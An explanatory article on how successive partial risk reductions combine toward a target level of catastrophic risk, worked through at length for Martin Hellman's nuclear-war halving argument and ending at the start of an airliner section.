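# How successive partial risk reductions combine to reach a target level of catastrophic risk

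## How risk reductions combine, and what a target is

Some catastrophes may be hundreds or thousands of times more likely than people would knowingly accept. Nuclear war is the usual example. No single treaty, device or procedure seems able to reduce the risk that much, so some engineers and risk analysts propose reducing it in stages. Each measure removes part of the remaining risk, until what is left falls below an acceptable level. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, made this argument about nuclear weapons in an essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, discussed in the next section. The same arithmetic applies to airliners, reactors, dikes and proposals for controlling advanced AI.

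Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and somebody has declared 1 in 100,000 a year acceptable. Both numbers are illustrative. The acceptable level is the *target*, and the risk that remains after all the measures so far is the *residual risk*. To meet the target, measures must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. There must also be good grounds for believing that the residual risk has reached the target, which is often harder.

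### Annual and cumulative risk

The 1% is an *annual risk*, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year. *Cumulative risk* is the probability that it happens at least once over a stated period. If the annual risk p stays constant, getting through N years means getting through each of them in turn, which has probability (1 − p)^N. So:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

An annual risk of 1% comes to about 63% over a century, and an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 comes to about 0.1%. When the risk is small, we can multiply it by the number of years. Hellman does this in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students, where 0.1% a year becomes roughly 10% over a hundred years. Multiplying fails when the answer gets large, since a hundred years at 1% would give 100%. People often ask Hellman for the probability of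 a nuclear war without naming a period, but the question can't be answered without one.

Treating p as constant is a simplification, because a programme of risk reduction aims to lower it. How fast the programme lowers p matters as well as how low p ends up. Suppose the annual risk is 1% for the first ten years and then halves every decade. After a century the annual risk is on target, but the cumulative risk over that century is about 18%, and more than half of it falls in the first decade, before any measure has taken effect. If the same ten halvings came at two-year intervals, the cumulative risk would be about 4%.

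### Relative and absolute reduction

"A 10% reduction in risk" can be relative or absolute. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a formula for each in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. A *relative reduction* of f takes a risk r to (1 − f) × r, while an *absolute reduction* of f takes it to r − f. If the risk is 80%, a 10% relative reduction lowers it to 72% and a 10% absolute reduction lowers it to 70%. If the risk is 10%, the relative reduction lowers it to 9% and the absolute reduction lowers it to zero.

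A long series of steps looks very different in relative and absolute terms. The first halving of a 1% risk removes half a percentage point. The tenth removes about a thousandth of a percentage point, some five hundred times less, but it brings the risk closer to the target by the same factor of two. Progress towards a target is best measured by relative reduction, but the expected harm a step averts in a year is best measured by absolute reduction. In absolute terms the last few steps seem to achieve little unless the harm is enormous, so anyone who proposes to close a thousand-fold gap has to justify them.

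### The product rule and the number of steps

Let r1 be the relative reduction from one measure, r2 the share of the remaining risk that the next measure removes, and so on. Then:

residual risk = starting risk × (1 − r1) × (1 − r2) × … × (1 − rn)

Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, illustrate the rule with three factors that individually leave 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of injuries. Together they leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, a reduction of 49.6%. Adding the individual reductions of 10%, 20% and 30% would give 60%, which is too high because it counts some prevented injuries more than once. With enough measures, the sum would exceed 100%.

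If every step removes the same share r, then n steps multiply the risk by (1 − r)^n. To close a gap G, the starting risk divided by the target, this has to equal 1/G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = −ln(G), and therefore:

n = ln(G) / −ln(1 − r)

rounded up to a whole number of steps.

| Relative reduction at each step | Steps for a gap of 100 | Steps for a gap of 1,000 | Steps for a gap of 10,000 |
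|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 20% | 21 | 31 | 42 |
| 10% | 44 | 66 | 88 |

The number of halvings needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the starting risk and the target. It is easy to misjudge the starting risk by a factor of ten when the event has never happened, but that would change a plan of ten halvings to fourteen or seven, which is inconvenient but manageable. Errors in the estimated effect of each measure matter more, because they compound. If ten measures are each expected to halve the risk but remove only 40% of it, the remaining risk is about six times the target. The section on spacecraft contamination covers effects that are this uncertain.

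Small reductions in risk have combined to make Norwegian roads much safer. In the trend that Elvik and Høye fitted, the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 54.1% between 2000 and 2019. They estimated each factor's contribution by calculating how many casualties there would have been without it. For 2010, the trend gave 982 casualties, and they estimated that there would have been 1,059 without the safety treatments on highways. The treatments therefore left 982/1,059 = 0.927 of the casualties, a relative reduction of 7.3%. Lower traffic speeds contributed most to the overall decline, ahead of better roads and safer cars, but no factor dominated.

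This is mildly encouraging for the staged approach. A fall of 54% is little more than one halving, and it took nineteen years, even though the field had hundreds of casualties a year to learn from. The factors in the study account for 59% of the decline, and Elvik and Høye call their figures educated guesses at best, since nobody can rerun the two decades without one of the factors.

### Barriers multiply, pathways add

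Every measure discussed so far acts on the whole risk. Most real measures act on only part of it, and their value depends on which part.

A *pathway* is one distinct way the catastrophe could happen. A *barrier* is a safeguard on a pathway. Barriers act in series, so a pathway leads to catastrophe only if all its barriers fail, and their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs about once in ten years and is followed by three barriers, each of which fails one time in ten. The pathway then leads to catastrophe about once in 10,000 years. Adding a fourth barrier of the same quality reduces this to about once in 100,000 years.

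Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, write the probability that a given threat kills everyone as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any one factor halves p, whereas lowering c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.1 × g × e, which may be large or close to zero. They advise asking which factor one can halve the most times with the money available. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because the damage is global almost at once, so the money should go to deflecting the asteroid or securing food supplies. Since the cheap ways to lower any one factor run out, a big enough budget should be spread over all three.

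Pathways run in parallel. Any one of them is enough to cause the catastrophe, so their probabilities add. (Reliability engineers often use "series" and "parallel" the other way round, because their diagrams trace what keeps a system working.) An exact calculation would subtract the chance that two pathways lead to the catastrophe at once, but this makes little difference for rare events. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) accepts the sum as accurate when the events are independent and their probabilities are below 0.1.

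Suppose the 1% annual risk is split equally among five pathways, at 0.2% each. Closing one completely leaves 0.8%, while halving all five leaves 0.5%. Even closing four completely leaves 0.2%, which is 200 times the target of 1 in 100,000. Meeting the target requires reducing all five, for instance to 1 in 500,000 each. Analysts call such a division of the permitted total a *risk budget*. If each measure acts on only one pathway, halving the total ten times takes fifty halvings, ten for each pathway.

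An overlooked pathway is a worse problem. Suppose a hundredth of the starting risk of 1% a year comes from a pathway nobody has listed. That share is easy to miss within the original 1%, but at 1 in 10,000 a year it is ten times the target. No amount of work on the listed pathways will bring the total risk below 1 in 10,000. NASA warns analysts that a calculated probability of one in a billion or less is fictitious and usually means they have missed likelier ways of failing.

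Industrial safety studies make a simpler version of the mistake. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through a tank of this type for Britain's Health and Safety Executive and lists five ways to overfill it:

- the level gauge sticks or reads low;
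- an operator opens the valves to the wrong tank;
- someone miscalculates the free space;
- the ship pumps too much;
- the inlet valve fails open.

For the wrong-tank error, Chambers assumes a chance of 1 in 200 per filling and 50 fillings a year, which gives 0.25 errors a year. With no protection, that error alone could cause an overfill every four years. He has seen many studies that calculate the protection needed from a single starting event. Others consider each event separately and design for the worst one. Either way, the tank can end up with too little protection, because the other events still happen. If all five events were equally frequent, the protection would fall short by a factor of five.

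### Independence, and measures that count once

The probability that two barriers A and B both fail is the probability that A fails times the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. The barriers are *independent* if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails, and only then can one multiply their stand-alone failure probabilities. Under full dependence, B fails whenever A does, so the pair reduces risk no more than A alone. If each barrier fails one time in ten, the pair fails one time in 100 under independence and one time in ten under full dependence. If B fails in half of the cases where A fails, the pair fails one time in 20.

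Probabilities can be multiplied even when events depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the events before it. NASA gives the example of a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. The analyst multiplies the probability of a leak, the probability that a leak is large enough to explode, and the probability that a leak of that size meets a source of ignition.

On Chambers's tank, the high-level alarm uses the same gauge that operators use to decide when to stop filling. The alarm may count for up to a tenfold risk reduction if the ship pumps too much while the gauge is working, but it gives no reduction if the gauge has stuck, because it won't sound. The tank therefore has a separate automatic trip. For nuclear sites, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation describes five levels of defence that should be as independent of one another as practicable. When a single cause defeats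 several barriers together, this is called a common-cause failure, which the section on reactors discusses.

The same condition applies to measures that follow one another in time. In the product rule, r2 has to be the share of the *remaining* risk that the second measure removes with the first already in place, which may be very different from the reduction it achieved in a trial on its own. Rune Elvik (2014), in *Problems in determining the optimal use of road safety measures*, gives the example of speed limiters in cars and speed cameras beside the road. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 30 of 100 deaths a year come from speeding, and that either measure alone would prevent all 30. Using the stand-alone reduction of 30% for both measures predicts 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 remaining deaths. The true number is 70, because both measures prevent the same 30 deaths. With the limiters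 in place, the cameras remove none of the remaining risk, so r2 is zero and the product rule correctly gives 100 × 0.7 × 1 = 70.

Partial overlap is more common and harder to handle. Elvik estimated how many deaths a package of Norwegian road safety measures would prevent, from a baseline of 236 a year. Adding up the stand-alone effects gave 164. The product rule gave 120, and a version adjusted for overlap gave 108. The adjustment assumes that the strongest measure weakens the others, and raises the product of the remaining shares to the power of the smallest share. For the earlier shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 0.504^0.7 = 0.619, so the combined reduction falls from 49.6% to 38.1%.

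The overlap rule is a rule of thumb. Elvik's earlier comparison of the two methods, *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects*, rests on a few studies of places that had received several measures at once. Ten halvings would reduce a risk 1,024-fold if they were independent, but only 32-fold under the overlap rule. Nobody has shown that the rule holds outside road safety, or for ten large steps. Still, moderate overlap could remove most of a thousand-fold improvement even if no single measure failed.

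Interactions can also help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions out of their formula, but they give one harmful example and one helpful one. Travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, and they might also happen to hinder people who were planning an attack.

### Three routes to a target

The target has to be set separately from this arithmetic, usually in one of three ways. The cases that follow work through them with real numbers.

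One way to set a target is to compare the risk with others that people already accept. Hellman considers a failure rate for nuclear deterrence of 1 in 100 million a year acceptable because it is comparable to the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact. In his Stanford handout, he suspects that the vast majority of people would not put up with more than 1 in 10,000 a year. The first figure is a level he regards as safe and the second is his guess at the most people would bear, so they are consistent, but they are more than thirteen halvings apart. Another weakness of comparison is that people may tolerate a risk without approving of it, as they do with asteroids, largely because they have had no choice.

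Another way to set a target is to weigh the cost of safety against the harm avoided. Elvik defines the best use of a safety measure as the level at which a little more of it would cost as much as it saves. The target is then a result of the calculation rather than an input. One analysis he cites put the benefit of compulsory bicycle helmets at 550 Norwegian kroner per child against a cost of 500, and at 735 kroner per adult against a cost of 1,000, which favours a law for children only. British safety law takes a related approach by requiring that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable". Elvik concludes that the calculation can give a range at best, because costs, effects and interactions are all imprecisely known. The harm from a catastrophe is also hard to price, and that price determines whether the last few halvings of risk, which are small in absolute terms, are worth paying for.

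The remaining route is to require a lower probability for a larger harm. In the simplest version, the probability falls in proportion to the harm, so an accident that kills 1,000 people has to be 100 times rarer than one that kills ten. A stricter version squares that ratio, so the larger accident has to be 10,000 times rarer, on the ground that a society suffers more from one great disaster than from the same number of deaths spread over many small ones. The stricter version widens the gap by another factor of 100, which takes seven more halvings to close.

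## Nuclear war: the argument for halving the risk again and again

Hellman has spent some forty years arguing that the world can't go on relying on nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 2008 he proposed treating deterrence as an engineer would treat a reactor: estimate how often it will fail, decide what failure rate would be acceptable, and keep making improvements until the first number falls to the second. His short essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

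1. The annual risk of nuclear war is thousands of times higher than society should accept.
2. No single step can cut the risk a thousand-fold.
3. Society therefore has to find a way to halve the risk, then halve it again, and continue until the risk is acceptable.

The argument is incomplete because its premises show only that one step won't be enough, not that ten suitable steps exist or that the later ones are politically possible. Hellman answers that early steps change what is possible. In a longer article for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he gives the example of the abolition of American slavery. In 1835 a Boston mob dragged the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison through the streets, and in 1838 another mob burned down the Philadelphia building where an antislavery convention had met. Few people at the time could imagine slavery ending within thirty years. Hellman thinks the riots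 were a sign of progress, because in 1787 there had hardly been an antislavery movement for mobs to attack.

He declines to list the later steps towards nuclear safety for the same reason. He thinks they would sound naive today, just as it would have sounded naive in 1980 to predict that a Soviet leader would lift censorship and let republics secede. This is a fair point about the limits of foresight, but weak evidence that the steps exist. Abolition was chosen as an example because it succeeded, and many other reform movements have stalled halfway.

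Hellman also claims that knowing how far the risk exceeds an acceptable level stops people from relaxing too early. When the Cold War ended, public concern about nuclear weapons disappeared, although the weapons remained. If people had believed that the risk was a thousand times too high, they would have understood that even a tenfold reduction left it a hundred times too high. This part of the argument holds even if the estimates are far off, since a tenfold reduction in a risk 300 times too high would still leave it 30 times too high.

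His last condition is very demanding. The risk is acceptable only if the world, once it reaches the safe state, can't slide back to where it started.

### Estimating the starting risk

We can infer little about the annual risk of nuclear war from the decades without one. Hellman compares them to tossing a weighted coin fifty times and getting fifty tails. We could then be 95% confident that the chance of heads is between zero and 6% per toss. The record is therefore consistent with both a risk of 6% a year, which would be intolerable, and a risk of one in a billion, which would hardly matter.

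To narrow the range, an analyst can look at *precursors*, events that went only part of the way to a catastrophe. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. No one had died in a Concorde accident before the crash of July 2000. But its tyres had been failing between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash was a chain of four events: a burst tyre, a ruptured tank, a fire and the loss of the aircraft. The first two had happened repeatedly, so an analyst could have estimated their probabilities before the crash.

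Hellman's 2008 estimate applies the same method to one pathway, a crisis over Cuba. His Stanford University handout sets out the four steps.

- *An event that could start a crisis.* He counts three in the fifty years from 1960, or 6% a year: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba, and the American missile defence system planned for Eastern Europe.
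- *The event becomes a major crisis.* Only the Turkish missiles led to one, so he uses one third. Together with the first step, this gives a Cuban crisis in 2% of years.
- *Somebody uses a nuclear weapon.* He puts this at 10% to 50% for each major crisis.
- *The first use leads to full-scale war.* Again he uses 10% to 50%.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he can multiply them:

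lowest: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year

highest: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

Over a 78-year life, that is a chance of between 1.5% and about one in three.

The last two factors are matters of judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said one in 100. Hellman sets Bundy's figure aside because the Americans didn't know that the Soviet submarines they were forcing to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. That is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, though it doesn't tell us by how much. Replacing Hellman's 10% with Bundy's 1% lowers the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year.

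Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every pathway to nuclear war except a crisis like the Cuban one. That holds only if the four inputs are not too high, and the one-third input comes from a single crisis in three events.

Hellman later switched to a cruder method, with fewer numbers that could be wrong. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) estimates the annual risk to the nearest power of ten by ruling out the alternatives. A risk of 10% a year is almost certainly too high, because the chance of getting through sixty years without a war would have been about one in 400. Hellman also rejects 0.1%, which would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war. With a crisis like 1962 every sixty years or so, that period would contain more than fifteen such crises, and he doubts that humanity would survive ten. That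 leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. William Perry, a former US defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, told Hellman that he agreed.

The elimination is much weaker at the lower end. Hellman puts the chance of full-scale war in a crisis like 1962 at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, one such crisis every 66 years contributes 0.15% a year, which is closer to 0.1% than to 1%. Kennedy's odds, between one in three and even, would raise that to between 0.5% and 0.75%. For major crises alone to produce a risk of 1% a year, two in every three would have to end in war. False alarms and smaller crises add some risk, so 1% is a reasonable guess, but so is 0.2%. Hellman (2020) argues in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* that the difference hardly matters, because even 0.1% a year would be unacceptably high.

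### Choosing a target by comparison

Premise 1 also requires an acceptable level of risk, which Hellman gets by comparing nuclear war with familiar risks. A modern reactor is supposed to have at most a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year, and skydiving kills about one person per 100,000 jumps. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, living with deterrence is about as dangerous as living among 10,000 reactors, or making three parachute jumps a day with the whole world in the harness, as he puts it.

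Each of his comparisons can serve as a target. The last two columns below show how far each target is from a starting risk of 1% a year.

| Target, per year | Comparable risk | Reduction needed | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 reactors, or a parachute jump every month | 100-fold | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 reactors, or one jump a year | 1,000-fold | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | One modern reactor | 10,000-fold | 14 |
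| 1 in 100 million | An extinction-level asteroid impact | 1,000,000-fold | 20 |

Whether the risk is "thousands of times too high" depends a good deal on which figures one picks. Using his 2008 range and the reactor standard, Hellman got a gap of between 200 and 5,000 times. From the bottom of that range, 0.02%, one halving would reach the most lenient target in the table. Getting from 1% to the asteroid standard takes twenty halvings. The lenient combination isn't very plausible, since it assumes that a crisis like the Cuban one is the only thing that could go wrong. Most of the other combinations still require a long series of reductions.

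Matching a new risk to a familiar one can also produce a bad target. In 1955 a US Army office asked how often a nuclear weapon could acceptably explode by accident on American soil. According to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, which Hellman quotes, the office looked up how often earthquakes, floods and tornadoes had done similar damage over the previous fifty years and allowed the same rate for bombs. This gave an acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 a year for an atomic bomb. A risk of 1 in 125 a year amounts to a one-in-three chance of an accidental atomic explosion in the United States over fifty years.

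The comparisons also leave out the benefits people think they get from taking these risks. A skydiver enjoys the jump, and a reactor supplies electricity. Supporters of deterrence believe that it prevents large conventional wars, and if they are right, the calculation should include the deaths that would result from removing it. James Schlesinger, another former defence secretary, said in 2009 that the United States would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Hellman doesn't try to estimate that benefit. He argues that a full-scale war would be so harmful that only a tiny probability of one could be acceptable, which is plausible but doesn't establish how small the probability must be.

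In his 2020 comments he suggests that the target could fall over time, since a level of risk that would be unacceptable for a century might be tolerable for a decade. A falling target suits a staged programme better than a fixed one because the early stages can meet it.

### Does any lasting risk make war certain?

Twenty years before he proposed repeated halving, Hellman thought partial reductions were futile. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), he compared deterrence to Russian roulette. If someone keeps pulling the trigger, he argued, the gun eventually goes off, whether the chance of being shot is one in six or one in 600. He claimed that this holds even if the probability varies over time, and that a lower-risk strategy would not let humanity survive in the long run. In *Nuclear War*, a book chapter from the same period, he added that cutting the world's 50,000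 warheads to 25,000 would leave war just as inevitable.

For a constant risk he is right. For a varying risk it depends on how fast the risk falls. If the annual risks are p1, p2, p3 and so on, the chance of avoiding war for N years is:

(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pN)

As long as no single year makes war certain, this product shrinks to zero only if the sum p1 + p2 + p3 + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the chance that war never happens is greater than zero.

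Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every T years. The first T years add T × 1% to the sum, the next T years add half as much, the next a quarter, and so on for ever. The total can never exceed 2T × 1%. When the annual risks are small, the cumulative risk is very close to 1 − e^(−sum), which gives:

| Time taken to halve the risk | Sum of all future annual risks | Chance that war ever happens |
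|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | about 18% |
| 25 years | 50% | about 39% |
| 50 years | 100% | about 63% |
| It never halves | No limit | 100% |

These probabilities cover the whole future, so Hellman's 1985 claim is false as he stated it. The risk of war can stay above zero forever without a war ever happening.

However, the risk must decline towards zero quickly enough. Suppose it is 1% a year in the first decade, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The risk gets as close to zero as one likes, but the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so war is certain eventually. The chance of war passes 50% only after nearly 6,000 years.

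War also becomes certain eventually if the halvings stop at a target. But if they stop at 1 in 100,000 a year, the cumulative chance of war takes about 70,000 years to reach 50%. Certainty over infinite time is a poor reason to reject such a target. A later section covers how low the risk must go for humanity to survive in the long run. For anyone alive now, the table's more important result is the effect of speed. Halving the risk every fifty years instead of every ten adds 45 percentage points to the chance of war.

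In 1985 Hellman's solution was a permanent third state of the world, which he called a world beyond war. Even in that model, a partial reduction in risk helps. If each year brings a chance p of war and a chance q of reaching safety, the chance that war comes first is p/(p + q). With both at 1%, it is 50%. Halving the annual risk of war lowers it to 33%, because humanity has more time to reach safety. By 2008 Hellman had replaced the world beyond war with a state of "acceptable risk", and the halving programme makes sense only on that later view.

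### What forecasters expect from six policies

Hellman never says what a halving would consist of. The closest thing to an answer is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The survey asked 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on it.

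The median expert estimated 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over about twenty years, those are annual risks of roughly 0.25% and 0.05%. Hellman's 1% a year amounts to 18% over the same period, which is at about the 75th percentile of the experts' estimates. His estimate is even further above the median expert's than it appears, because it covers only full-scale war, while the survey also counts smaller wars. Earlier surveys don't settle which estimate is right. Williams and colleagues convert them into annual rates from about 0.05% to 2.2%, but the questions ranged from any nuclear attack to the loss of a tenth of humanity.

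The experts also divided the risk among possible causes. They judged Russia and NATO the most likely pair to cause a catastrophe, but spread the risk fairly evenly over five theatres: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Even a settlement that removed all the risk between Russia and NATO would therefore leave most of the total in place. A thousand-fold reduction requires lowering the risk in all five, and some of the governments involved have never signed an arms control treaty with their rival.

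The survey then asked how much each of six policies would reduce the risk. These are the median answers:

| Policy | Reduction, experts | Reduction, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| "Failsafe" reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways its weapons could go off by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% |
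| Assessment of the risks from AI | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Signature of a treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | |

The bundle would therefore roughly halve the risk. Combining the experts' six figures with the product rule would give a reduction of 65%, so they seem to expect some overlap between the policies. For the superforecasters, the rule gives only 36%, less than the 42% they expect from the bundle. Perhaps they think the policies reinforce one another, but a six-point gap is weak evidence for this. Multiplying medians is also imprecise, because the median respondent may differ from one question to the next.

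Cutting the risk a thousand-fold would take ten such bundles by the experts' estimates and thirteen by the superforecasters'. Reaching 1 in 100,000 a year would take about eight, starting from either group's own estimate of the current risk. The middle half of the experts estimated that the bundle would cut the risk by between 31% and 80%, so a thousand-fold cut could take anywhere from five bundles to nineteen. Each additional bundle would need new policies, and these six policies are presumably among the more promising ones.

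Adoption is the harder problem. The experts gave the communications network a 15% chance of being adopted, rising to 25% if a nonprofit had $500 million to campaign for it. Since the network would cut the risk by a quarter, those ten extra percentage points would reduce the expected risk by about 2.5%. Halving the expected risk once would take nearly thirty equally effective campaigns.

All of these figures are opinions. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where four of the five theatres lie in whole or in part. Some participants doubted that the policies would help at all. Eight per cent of the experts thought that ending sole authority would increase the risk, because it would slow the American response in a crisis and make the deterrent less credible, and 3 per cent thought the whole bundle would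 be destabilising.

### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, wrote a two-part article with Hellman in 2021 and argued in his half for describing the danger in words. Hellman accepts that most people respond better to words, but he also wants numbers because opponents can otherwise dismiss the danger as a matter of opinion. James Scouras, who works on nuclear risk at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warned that a step-by-step analysis would need great care to keep the analyst's biases out of the answer. Hellman followed his advice to stick to orders of magnitude for now.

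Hellman had hoped for a better estimate than one person could provide. In *How risky is nuclear optimism?*, Hellman (2011) called on Congress to request a risk analysis of deterrence from the National Academies, which advise the American government on scientific questions. Congress mandated a study in the defence authorisation act for 2020. In his comments to the study committee, Hellman asked for much less than he had in 2008. He thought a full analysis was impractical for a small initial study, and recommended a rough estimate of the annual risk and a judgement about the highest acceptable level.

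Rough numbers are good enough to justify starting, because almost nobody's estimate puts the present risk anywhere near one in a million.

Estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war are not good enough to show when we can stop reducing it. To be 95% confident from the record of peace alone that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 per year, we would need about 300,000 years without a war. Hellman has suggested counting major crises instead, but by his count there has been only one in 66 years, the Cuban missile crisis, so it would take centuries to notice that the rate had halved. Smaller incidents are frequent enough to count. He lists dozens, from false alarms to the 1999 stand-off at Pristina airport in Kosovo, where a British general refused an American order, saying "I'm not starting World War III for you". However, nobody knows how many such incidents are equivalent to one Cuban missile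 crisis, and a fall in their number could be due to better safety or chance.

### Could one political change do more?

The staged approach may seem too timid. Gorbachev's reforms arguably did more to reduce the risk of nuclear war in five years than any hotline or inspection regime, and nobody planned them as one of ten steps.

The same arithmetic works for large reductions. Removing 90% of the risk equals a little over three halvings, and if the goal is a thousandfold reduction, the risk must still fall by a factor of 100 afterwards. Hellman complains that people mistook the large reduction at the end of the Cold War for a complete one. He quotes an October 2001 column in which Michael McFaul, later the American ambassador to Russia, urged Washington to seize an unprecedented chance for a new relationship with Russia, but Hellman doesn't think it did.

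The objection is stronger as a point about priorities. If most of the reduction comes in rare political openings, people who care about the risk should spend less effort on 5% improvements and more on preparing for the next opening. Hellman is closer to this view than his talk of halving suggests. Disarmament comes late in his programme, and the early steps are changes in how governments think about national security, which could reduce the risk a lot or not at all.

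### Rivals who offset each other's safety measures

A nuclear power may respond to a safety measure in a way that cancels its benefit. If a better hotline makes crises less likely to escalate, leaders may become more willing to start them. If the hotline halves the chance that each crisis leads to nuclear war but the number of crises doubles, the annual risk stays the same. This effect is known as *risk compensation*. One reason to expect it between nuclear rivals in particular is that each side uses the danger of war to put pressure on the other.

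In his chapter on risk assessment, Hellman quotes a 1995 report from the US Strategic Command, which controls the American nuclear arsenal. The report warned against appearing "too fully rational and cool-headed" and recommended letting adversaries fear that some elements might be out of control. A planner who thinks like this will believe that some safety measures reduce leverage and will look for ways to restore it.

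Measures that protect only one side are the most likely to provoke the other. Americans regarded the missile defences planned for Eastern Europe as harmless, but Russian leaders saw them as part of an encirclement. In 2008 a Russian newspaper reported that Moscow might respond by basing nuclear bombers in Cuba, which Moscow later denied. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly in response to the American missiles in Turkey.

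No one knows how large the effect is. If rivals added back enough risk to turn each halving into a 29% reduction, a thousand-fold cut would take twenty steps instead of ten. If they added back all the risk that each step removed, no number of steps would achieve that cut.

Hellman answers that the danger of a measure has to be weighed against the present risk. A reform that might add 0.01% a year would be reckless if the risk today is one in a million, but well worth trying if the risk is 1% and the reform could halve it. He also wants to begin with steps that don't change military forces, such as studying the risk or questioning old assumptions about security, because a rival has no reason to offset them. But these steps don't make anyone safer until a government acts on them, and the rival then has something to respond to.

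### Gains that don't last

The product rule assumes that each reduction is still in place when the next is made. Hellman's own estimates show how quickly a reduction can be lost. He put the risk at about 1% a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and at about 1% a *month* while the war continued. If he is right, the war raised the risk roughly twelvefold, enough to cancel about three and a half halvings. He offers both figures as order-of-magnitude judgements, and he bases the second on little more than the opinions of people like Perry and a list of alarming incidents.

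The 2024 forecasts support the same conclusion with smaller numbers. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and would multiply their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if they learned the invasion was going to happen. That increase would more than cancel the reduction from all six policies combined. The 2.3 measures how much the news would change an expert's estimate, which may differ from how much the invasion itself would raise the risk.

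Arsenals have been more stable than political relations. The world had 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,700 in 2022. Hellman's intermediate goal is 1,000, which would still allow deterrence, since Kennedy was deterred during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by the thought that a few Soviet missiles might survive an attack. Measured in halvings, the world had come 40% of the way to that goal by 2022. But Hellman says the risk rose during these reductions to a level not seen since the missile crisis, so he warns that smaller arsenals alone don't bring safety.

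The treaties behind the reductions have not lasted as well. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and the two countries had already used the one extension the treaty allowed. None of the six policies in the survey would restore those limits.

This is why Hellman insists on a state of no return. Suppose the world reduces the annual risk of nuclear war to the target of 1 in 100,000, but each year there is a 1% chance of returning to today's conditions for twenty years, with a 1% risk of war each year. Each relapse carries an 18% chance of war, so relapses add 0.18% to the annual risk, about 180 times the target. To keep their contribution within the target, the chance of a relapse would have to be below about 1 in 18,000 a year.

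Disarmament alone couldn't guarantee that. As Hellman observed in the 1980s, people would still know how to build the weapons, and in a war they would be under enormous pressure to do so. He prefers to leave open exactly what the safe state would be until the world is closer to it. But a relapse rate that low would require the great powers to stay on good terms for longer than recorded history, so in practice the safe state would also have to limit the damage from a relapse, for instance by making rearmament slow and easy to detect.

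## Airliners: a risk that has halved about every ten years

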